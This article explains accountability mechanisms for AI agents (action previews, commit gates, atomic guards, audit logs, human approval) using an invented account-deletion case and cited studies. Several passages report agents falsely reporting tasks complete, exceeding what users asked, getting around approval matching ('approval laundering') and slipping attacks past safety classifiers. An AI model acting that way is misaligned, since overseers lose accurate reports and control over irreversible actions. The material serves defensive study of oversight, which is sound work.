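# Accountability for actions taken with AI: previews before execution, checks afterwards, and logs of what the system did and why

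## What it takes to hold someone to account for an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation, such as by editing a file, sending a message, making a payment or deleting database records. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office administration. When an agent's action goes wrong, somebody has to be able to find out what happened, whether anyone had permitted it and who is accountable for it. The main mechanisms for this are a preview and approval before the action, a check of the result afterwards, and a log kept throughout.

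### From a model's output to a real effect

A language model by itself produces only text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation with specified arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the contents of each request as the tool's name, its input, and a unique identifier that later matches the request to its result.

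Ordinary software carries out the actions a model requests. A program sends the model the user's message and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls. The program reads the arguments, runs the operation and returns the output to the model, which then either makes another call or writes its final answer. The model sees only a tool's description and output, not its code. If a tool returns "done" after doing half the job, the model can't detect this without making another call to check.

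Who can step in on an agent's tool call depends on where the code runs. For most tools, the organisation using the agent runs the call in its own software, which can refuse the request, record it or show it to a person before anything happens. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the organisation usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

The agent's closing message is also just text, and it can be wrong about what the tools did. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on a machine, then had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client instead, without robustly checking that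 the sensitive information was gone. The study covers eleven cases from a deliberately adversarial exercise, so it shows that such false reports happen but doesn't estimate how often.

### An invented example: 312 accounts become 352

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it.

An employee asks the company's AI agent to delete inactive customer accounts. The agent's software produces a preview showing that the action will delete 312 accounts. An engineer reads the preview and approves the deletion. A scheduled program that runs every night, independently of the agent, then marks 40 more accounts inactive. When the deletion runs, it removes 352 accounts.

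Several parties were involved in those 352 deletions. The usual terms for them come from the EU's AI Act. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, uses these terms to sort out who held which position. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system "under its authority". The study also looks at who supplied the component that failed. A deployer that built that component itself holds both positions.

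An agent can have two providers, because the Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models from providers of the systems built on them, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. If the company in the example built its agent around an outside developer's model, the developer is the model provider, and the company is both system provider and deployer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), allows for this overlap and adds the suppliers of platforms and tools to the parties involved. Inside the company, those parties are the tool owner (the team that maintains the deletion operation), the employee who made the request, the engineer who approved it, and whoever runs the nightly job. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the word "recipient" for people like the customers, who experience an AI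 system's action without having had any part in producing it.

Each of these parties has different, incomplete information. The model provider could not have foreseen this company's combination of tools and scheduled jobs. The tool owner may not know that an agent calls the tool, and the engineer saw only a number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the parties to such a chain.

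### Accountability needs someone to answer to

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrower meaning than the common one, in which people apply the word to almost anything they approve of in an institution. He wrote about European public bodies, but the definition does not depend on that setting.

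To be held to account, an actor first tells the forum what it did, which after a failure usually means giving reasons as well as data. The forum then questions the actor, asking whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate, and passes judgment. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. These need not follow, but they must be possible, or the actor is only volunteering information.

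In the deletion case, the actor and forum could be the company and a data-protection authority, or the engineer and a manager. The agent does not fit the actor's role because Bovens has people and organisations in mind, and a fine or a dismissal means nothing to a language model. IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Shapira and colleagues also reserve "responsibility" for humans and institutions.

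Under this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The company could publish its complete logs and still answer to nobody. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) apply this point to agents and argue that a log may be evidence within an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself.

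Accountability in Bovens's sense looks backwards. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps that feature but allows that a forum may monitor conduct as it happens. Approving a deletion beforehand is therefore a form of control, which becomes part of accountability when someone later has to explain the approval. Expecting to explain it can still improve the approval because, as Bovens notes, actors who expect a bad judgement tend to adjust their conduct in advance.

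Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what to a decision that passed through many people. Anyone investigating the 352 deletions would recognise this difficulty. The reverse is the problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. For example, a customer who lost an account needs to know which company is responsible and how to get the account back, while an engineer tracing the fault needs the arguments of the tool call.

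### Auditability and auditing

A forum needs evidence to judge an agent's action, and software has to be designed to leave good evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for others to judge its conduct. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

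Nian and colleagues have a thinner notion of accountability than Bovens. It requires that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility, but it doesn't require a forum that asks questions, or any consequences. The two accounts fit together well enough if a forum receives the audit's result and acts on it. Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a manager can dismiss an engineer on a hunch. But it holds for the judgements worth having, which are those the manager could defend afterwards.

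What would a defensible result contain? Nian and colleagues write the audit verdict as a tuple of five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. For each part, the table gives the auditor's question and an invented example of how the deletion records could fall short.

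| Part | Auditor's question | A gap in the deletion records |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | The log has an entry for a deletion, without the arguments or the number of accounts removed. |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | The deletion is there in full, but earlier attempts and retries are not. |
| Compliance (ν) | Did it follow the policy? | Company policy forbids deleting accounts with open orders, and no entry has a field for open orders. |
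| Responsible party (r) | Who was responsible? | The log attributes the deletion to "agent", without the employee who asked for it. |
| Integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the evidence? | The log looks complete, but any administrator can edit it unnoticed. |

On the first part, Nian and colleagues use two measures, because a log can fail in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details recorded for each action that appears. A log that lists every tool call but records only the tool's name would be nearly useless, with a coverage of 1 and a fidelity close to 0.

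Their example for context is an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the email went through on the first try or on a retry that got around the policy.

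An auditor can find that an action complied with a policy, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide. The third result occurs whenever the policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries. Logging more events of the same kind does not help. In the open-orders row above, the auditor still could not decide after ten thousand more entries without that field. The people who choose the log's fields therefore determine which questions anyone can answer from it, before they know what will go wrong. The framework also covers only structural policies, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer.

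Responsibility in a deployed system usually runs along a chain from user to agent, skill (a packaged set of instructions and code that the agent can load), tool and service, perhaps with a human approval in between. Logs tend to capture only the last link. If one agent hands a task to a second, and the second calls an outside service, the record may contain the second agent's call and nothing about the first agent. The chain also leaves out the nightly job in the deletion case, which changed data that the deletion depended on but never called the deletion tool and was never called by the agent. To cover such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that links two components whenever the output of one influenced the action of the other. A log of the agent's tool calls alone would not contain the link between the nightly job and the deletion.

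Integrity supports the other four parts, since a complete record that someone has secretly altered is worse than an incomplete but unaltered one. Tamper-evident logging is meant to expose such changes.

Nian and colleagues say that each part can fail while the others hold, and the table supports this, though they note that compliance depends on action and context. If the record of an approval is lost, nobody can determine whether policies about approvals were followed either. The framework is still more an argument than a tested procedure. Its supporting experiments use the group's own tools, and the paper does not include a complete audit of any deployed system.

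The tuple does not include reasons, although Bovens requires the actor to explain and justify their conduct. The engineer can explain why she approved. The model's nearest equivalent is its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Whether that text reflects what determined the output is an empirical question.

### Evidence from before, after and throughout

No single moment supplies all five parts, so the evidence has to come from several.

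An action preview states what an action will do before it happens. The preview often feeds a commit gate, a checkpoint that allows any action that would change a system's state, blocks it, or refers it to a person. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. Together, the preview and the approval are evidence of what somebody agreed to.

Post-execution verification means comparing the actual result with what someone requested, approved or claimed. For the deletion, that could mean counting how many accounts are gone. The comparison is most useful when it relies on something other than the agent's own report, as the case of the disabled email client shows.

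The audit log records actions, approvals and results over the whole period so that others can examine them later. It links the preview to the approval and the approval to the result. An investigator can sometimes infer a missing piece from what survives, but cannot recreate a detail that left no trace.

Public descriptions of agent systems say far more about recording what an agent does than about stopping it or checking its work. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts. They could clearly identify monitoring traces in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, a validator independent of the acting system in 4, and any means of recovery in 2. They chose the sample for its technical detail, so it does not represent the field, and a company may well have controls that it never describes in public.

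An investigator who arrives the morning after the 352 deletions would want to ask:

- What did the preview contain besides the number 312, and when did the software compute it?
- Did the engineer approve 312 particular accounts, or a rule to delete whatever was inactive?
- What arguments did the tool call carry, and did they match the preview?
- When did the nightly job run, who owns it, and did anyone know that the deletion depended on its output?
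- Did anyone, or any program, compare 352 with 312 afterwards?
- What did the agent report to the employee who had asked for the deletion, and on what basis?
- Which policy applied that night, and does the record contain enough to decide whether the deletion broke it?
- Could anyone have changed the log since?
- Would running the recorded process again produce the same call?
- Which 40 customers lost accounts that were not in the preview's count, can the company restore them, and who owes them an explanation?

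## How an action preview is made and tied to what is executed

An action preview can be anything from a sentence about what the agent intends to do to a record of what a command did in a copy of the real system. In the invented deletion case, the engineer saw one number, 312, which was correct when the software computed it. A more detailed preview might have helped her, but it could not have stopped the nightly job from adding 40 accounts afterwards. Guarding against such changes requires tying the approval to the action that later runs.

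### Kinds of preview

The table lists six kinds of preview, roughly from least to most revealing, with invented details for the deletion.

| Preview | What the engineer might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in words | "Find the inactive accounts, then delete them" | Which accounts, and how the agent will select them |
| Exact tool call | `delete_accounts(status="inactive")` | How many accounts have that status |
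| Diff | The 312 rows that would disappear | What other programs do in response |
| Dry run | "Would delete 312 accounts and skip 5 under legal hold" | Anything the tool's dry-run mode does not work out |
| Simulation in a copy | 312 accounts gone, with 1,900 linked invoices | Effects outside the copy, such as emails to customers |
| Cumulative effects | Every change since the task began, including a customer list the agent exported earlier | Effects outside the copy, and steps the agent has not reached |

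When the preview is a plan in words, the agent's own model writes it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that drafts a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the sub-agent that will do it. The user can edit the list, and the agent starts only once the user accepts it. The researchers chose ordinary language because users would find a program harder to understand. But such a plan can't include details that don't exist yet. In one example, the agent will search for recent papers and then put the results in a spreadsheet, so the user accepts the second step without knowing what the spreadsheet will contain.

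To preview an exact tool call, the software around the model pauses the call before it runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a control layer that does this and shows a reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and any warning signs. For agents that write a program to call several tools, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the finished program and pauses if it finds a tool that needs approval.

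A tool call is a complete preview only if its arguments describe the whole effect. A file edit usually meets this test because the call contains the new text, but a command that starts other code does not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles a program again. A separate file of build instructions determines what the command deletes, so it deletes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

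A diff shows content before and after a change, line by line. Software can compute one whenever it has both versions, so diffs suit files and configuration. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, recommends pairing every "act" tool with a "propose" tool. Most of the agent's changes then pass through stored configuration, and separate deployment software applies them and can roll them back. A diff does not show the effects of applying a change. For example, a one-digit edit can take a service offline by setting its number of running copies to zero.

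A dry run uses the tool's own logic without making the change, so the tool's developers have to build it. The figure of 312 in the deletion case could have come from a dry run. The `make` program has a mode that prints commands instead of running them, which would expose the deletion of the source code in Wu and colleagues' example. But if the build instructions called a script, `make` would print only the script's name. Dry runs also handle sequences badly, because a dry run of the second step runs against a system in which the first step has not happened.

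A simulation can be a prediction or a real run in a copy. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that predicts the page a "Purchase" click would produce, and revises its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. As Wu and colleagues point out about a similar system, a prediction shows what a model expects to happen and not what the code does. Their own system, Caper, runs the real command:

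1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, and records the files it touches, the connections it attempts and the output it produces.
3. It condenses this record into a report of a few kilobytes, including the differences in small text files.
4. A separate model reads the report and allows or blocks the command. If it allows the command, the container keeps the result. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

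In one recorded case, the command `python3 scripts/check-deps.py` appeared to check the software a project depends on. Caper's report showed that the script read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside addresses, neither of which was evident from the command itself, and the approving model blocked it.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 programming tasks that each contained a hazard. Caper let harm through in 6.7% of them, and the best of the others in 14.8%. On a second set, built by hiding harmful code inside tools, the figures were 7.8% and 35.3%. That gap is to be expected, since nobody reading only the command could see the harm. Caper's false-alarm rate is more informative, as it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. Observing an action's effects reduced both harm and false alarms, whereas predicting them reduced only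 harm.

A preview of cumulative effects helps when many small actions add up. An agent that deleted 312 accounts in batches of fifty would produce seven previews that each look modest. Wu and colleagues describe YoloFS, a file system that collects an agent's changes in a staging area and has a person review them together before they become permanent. But this review comes late, when later steps may already have built on an early mistake.

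None of these previews covers much outside the organisation's own systems. Caper can undo a change to a file in the container, but nobody can undo an email or a payment. Caper therefore switches the network off and reports only the attempted connection, its destination and the files the process had read beforehand. The reviewer can't see how the outside service would have responded. If the next step depends on that response, the reviewer can't preview that step either, and the agent has to stop and ask again when it gets there.

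### Which actions need approval

Asking a person to approve every tool call would be slow, so most systems have to be selective. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of the software that runs agents, describes designs that range from no approval to one-off confirmations to explicit policies.

Magentic-UI's action guard is an early two-stage design. In the first stage, the developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button is labeled maybe, since the button could open a menu or place an order. In the second stage, a language model decides whether the user has to approve these uncertain cases. The labels are easy to inspect, but they describe types of action, so deleting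 one account and deleting 352 would get the same label.

Later designs describe effects in more detail. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), developers label each tool with one of four effects. The "destructive" label covers actions that can't be undone, including deleting data, contacting people and moving money. The agent must propose such an action and wait for confirmation. The same rule can then apply to both calendar and shop tools, including ones the model has never seen, as long as the model is shown the label. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment. The agent is instructed to consider how reversible an action is and how much it could affect, and not to treat approval in one context as approval in others. Both designs put the rule in the model's instructions, which the model can fail to follow.

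Other systems use separate software to decide whether an action may proceed. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sends the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy program, because permitting or forbidding whole tools is too coarse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode that lets file edits inside the project proceed and passes shell commands to a classifier. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that it misses 17% of real actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

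Aegis, the control layer from Yuan and colleagues, searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns associated with attacks or leaks, then applies the organisation's policies. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while the agent waits for a person to review them. It stopped all 48 attacks in a collection its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six being database queries with an "or" condition. It can't stop a call that bypasses its software. Its patterns also don't cover an ordinary deletion that removes too many accounts, so the company in the example would need its own policy for that.

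Interception adds little delay. Nian and colleagues, who include some of Aegis's developers, report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. A chart in the Aegis paper gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1. Both medians are far below the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. The test ran on a local installation, and a slower network would increase the delay. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable system, also over 1,000 calls and also from the system's own developer. Neither system's figures include the time a person spends deciding.

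### When an accurate preview misleads

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes two ways an action can fail. In a clean failure, the software refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent can try again. In a silent failure, the action has a different effect from the one intended. The deletion of 352 accounts was a silent failure, even though the preview was accurate and the tool worked correctly.

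This happened because the data changed between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in agents, which often read data in one step and act on it in the next, while other people and programs may be changing it. The study assembled 66 tasks with this weakness. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tools cut the rate of such flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%.

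The gap can also open within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that choose a button on a web page and then click it. If the page changes in between, the same click does something else. Human approval makes the gap longer, because a person may take minutes or hours to answer. In the invented example, the nightly job ran during that wait.

An approval can also end up covering something the person never approved. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, calls this "approval laundering" and traces it to the software that matches approvals to actions, without assuming an attacker or a misbehaving model. Cases include the following:

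- The agent adds a second command to the approved one, and the software treats the combination as approved.
- A helper agent uses an approval that the user gave to the main agent.
- A stored "always allow" rule from one session takes effect in a later one.
- The agent runs exactly the approved command, but the command sets off something else. For example, a user approves saving a set of changes to a project's history, and a script in the project first adds every other changed file to the set.
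- The description in the approval window does not disclose what the command does.

Wang's paper is a working draft that studies one product, Claude Code, in environments designed to expose these problems. It shows that they can occur, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

Comparing the approved call with the executed one would catch the added command but not the script, because in that case the two calls are identical and only their effects differ. Preventing that kind of failure requires a check closer to where the change happens.

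### Binding an approval to one action

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, recommend binding each decision to the exact proposal, the resource, the version of the evidence and the version of the policy. If any of these changes, the approval lapses. For the deletion, this could work as follows:

1. The software writes out the proposed call in full and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the call changes. The call lists the 312 account numbers. A call to delete "inactive accounts" would select different accounts at different times.
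2. It adds the identity of the resource, here the live customer database. An approval for a test copy then can't authorise a deletion in the real one.
3. It adds the version of the evidence, meaning the state of the data from which it computed the preview. This could be a version number that rises with every change to the account records.
4. It adds the version of the deletion policy. If the company bans the deletion of accounts with open orders an hour later, the approval lapses.
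5. The engineer sees a preview made from these same fields. Her approval adds her identity, the agent's identity, the session and an expiry time, and a separate program signs the whole record with a secret key.
6. Just before execution, the commit gate compares the record with the actual call and the current versions. If anything differs, it refuses and requests a new preview.

The fifth step resembles a token that Wang built as a defence. The token ties an approval to the person who gave it and to the agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted scope and expiry time. It can prevent a helper agent from reusing someone else's approval, but it can't block a script that runs inside an approved command. The agent must also have no access to the signing key, or it could sign approvals itself. In Wang's pilot, the key was in a file that an agent could have read.

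Designers have to make a practical choice about how much data the version number covers. A busy customer database changes every second, so a single version number for the whole database would cancel every approval before anyone could use it. A version number for the account statuses alone would still change when the nightly job ran, but at other times it would change much less often than one for the whole database.

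### How an atomic guard would have stopped the deletion

Even with all six steps, a short gap remains between the final comparison and the deletion. An atomic guard closes this gap by testing the condition inside the database transaction that makes the change. A transaction is a group of operations that the database carries out completely or not at all.

Suppose the tool call still specified all inactive accounts. The guarded deletion would first lock the data against other writers. It would then select the inactive accounts and compare them with the approved list of 312. If the two lists were identical, it would delete the accounts and release the lock. Otherwise, it would cancel the transaction and change nothing.

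The nightly job could then do no harm, whenever it ran. If it finished before the lock, the guard would count 352 accounts and block the deletion, and the engineer would get a new preview showing the additional 40. If it tried to write during the deletion, it would have to wait while the database deleted the 312 approved accounts, and the 40 newly inactive ones would remain.

The guard has to compare the accounts themselves. If 40 customers returned after the preview while 40 others became inactive, the total would still be 312 and a check of the number alone would pass. If the call listed the approved account numbers, the 40 newly inactive accounts would not be affected, but the guard would still need to check that each of the 312 was inactive, because a customer might have logged in since the preview.

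An atomic guard can protect only conditions that the database can test. If the company keeps its orders in another system, the customer database can't check for open orders during the transaction. The guard is then only partial, and the conditions it doesn't cover need other evidence.

### What happened when researchers tested commit gates

When a guard is partial or unavailable, the usual remedy is another check. Zheng and colleagues tested how much that helps in 2,880 simulated scenarios (48 types of task, each in ten variations under six conditions). The tasks involved job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access rights. An action counted as unsafe if its preconditions no longer held when it was executed, or if it would harmfully repeat something already done.

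In the main comparison, each proposal had to pass two checks by small language models. The checks used either the same model twice or two different models. Either both checks read data from the same upstream source, or one read an independently updated copy. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed both checks.

| | Both checks share a source | One check reads an independent source |
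|---|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3. One task shows why: an agent tries to change the structure of a database, which requires an approval that someone has just revoked. If two models read the same outdated copy, both find a valid approval, so their agreement adds little. When only the shared source was out of date, using an independent source cut the rate of wrong approvals from 81.7% to 7.3% with two different models. When every source had problems, 41.4% still got through.

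The effect also appeared when the test was repeated with simple rule-based checkers whose errors were independent by design, so it doesn't depend on the quirks of the two language models. Pairs with shared evidence wrongly approved 65.9%, against 22.8% for pairs with an independent source.

The two models were safer with an independent source, but they also blocked more legitimate work. They safely completed 27.5% of all tasks, compared with 40.6% when they shared a source. One of the models rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when it read the independent copy.

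The benefit did not carry over to questions about financial tables, apparently because the checking models could not interpret the tables. In 960 scenarios, one model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read the corrupted shared table and 20% when it read the correct independent one.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the agent would correct itself when given better evidence, allowing it one chance to revise each of 192 unsafe proposals. After the agent looked again at the shared source, 92.2% were still unsafe, compared with 69.8% after it looked at the independent source. The gate therefore needs to be able to reject a proposal regardless of what the agent has read.

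Checks also differ in cost, so the researchers built a controller that chooses among 37 combinations of them. It relies on facts available at the time, such as the age of the evidence and whether a guard exists. For each situation, it picks the combination with the lowest value of

cost − 4 × (share of tasks completed safely) + ν × (share of unsafe actions)

where ν sets how heavily risk counts. A second look at the shared source costs 1 unit, a guard 2, an independent source 3 and a person 10. With a target of at most 5% unsafe actions, the controller achieved 1.9%. It completed 38.2% of tasks safely without help and referred 31.4% to a person. On two types of fault that had been absent from its training, the unsafe share rose to 16% and 26%. The study also treats every referral to a person as safe, which is generous to human reviewers.

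The simulation could not test what happens when another program changes the data after the last check, so the group built a small live service with a real database and ran 216 episodes under each of eight gates. The agent's tasks were to change a database's structure, switch to a new snapshot of the data or restart a failed job.

| Gate | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
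| Two models, shared source | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one independent source | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial guard, before the transaction | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial guard, inside the transaction | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Two models, one independent source, then partial guard inside the transaction | 2.8% | 41.2% |
| Controller with partial guard inside the transaction | 4.2% | 68.5% |
| Full atomic guard | 0% | 81.0% |

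In 36 of the episodes, a separate program changed the data between the gate's last check and the action. All the gates that relied only on models then allowed the same 12 unsafe actions, because the models had read their evidence too early. Using an independent source made no difference. The partial guard allowed 16 unsafe actions when it ran before the transaction and 9 when it ran inside it. Those 9 involved conditions that the guard did not cover, such as a revoked approval.

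The full atomic guard allowed no unsafe action in any of the 216 episodes, and no other gate completed more tasks safely. The extra model checks brought no observed benefit where a database can test every necessary condition. Zero failures in 216 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither the advantage of the independent source in the live test nor that of moving the partial guard inside the transaction was statistically significant.

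The models were small (about 4 to 10 billion parameters) and ran on a single laptop. The live test used one local service and one competing program, and the researchers forced the timing of the 36 late changes. The results therefore show what each gate can and can't prevent, but not how often such collisions happen in a company's systems. They also don't cover actions spread across several services, where no single transaction can include every condition.

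A guard alone does not solve the problem of lost replies. In the live test, the service sometimes made the change but the connection broke before it could reply. The agent's software can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived, so it tries again and may repeat the action. Giving each request a unique identifier prevents this. If the service receives the same identifier twice, it returns its stored answer and does nothing else, which makes the retry idempotent (repeating it has no further effect). This worked for all 96 retried requests in the test. Without identifiers, some retries switched snapshots twice and left duplicate records. The invented deletion would need the same protection, because a second request to delete "all inactive accounts" would also remove any that had become inactive since the first.

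## How well people review previews before approving

An accurate preview is only useful if the person who receives it reads it, understands it and can refuse. But people tend to pay less attention as similar requests pile up (approval fatigue) and to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly (automation bias). In the hypothetical deletion case, the record of the engineer's approval would look the same whether she thought hard about the 312 accounts or approved on reflex.

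### One dangerous command among routine requests

The largest test of how well people review previews comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

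Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that stands in for the user in Claude Code's Auto Mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped only slightly, to 943. Both approved the remaining 110.

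Testers also got worse at catching dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They rejected about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, since even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five dangerous commands in six.

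These figures may be biased. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results to justify making Auto Mode the default on several paid plans. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone whose own database was at risk might have read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so it isn't clear which way the setting biased the result.

The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The best evidence on false alarms is an earlier test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier's first stage is a fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, that gives a yes or no. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic ran both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent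 had overstepped what the user wanted.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage therefore spares users many interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which got through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

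The invented deletion would be difficult for such a classifier. Its input would include the employee's request to delete inactive accounts and the agent's request to do exactly that, but not the tools' outputs, so it couldn't detect that the number had risen from 312 to 352.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in Auto Mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on more delicate systems. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

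Two outside companies also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to slip synthetic attacks past the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto Mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so Trajectory Labs' result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

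### What people do with approval requests at work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone isn't proof of that, because most requests are for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections will have nothing to do with danger, since a developer may simply prefer another design, but they do show that people read plans and are willing to refuse them. However, an approved plan doesn't fully determine what the agent does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that an agent with a goal also has room to decide how to pursue it, so its actions can depart from what the user wanted.

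Users' settings are stronger evidence that people avoid reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

Developers report mixed habits when reviewing an agent's permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said he read nothing when he had three hours to deliver a piece of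 work.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the person wants. This is a problem for systems that learn from past approvals which questions to stop asking. If a developer approved forty deletions in a hurry, such a system could make the next one without asking her.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't seem to bring the same care to approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% said they often approve at least one of these types without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all agent-written code. The difference between these careful reviewers and the other developers was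 not statistically significant.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain the gap.

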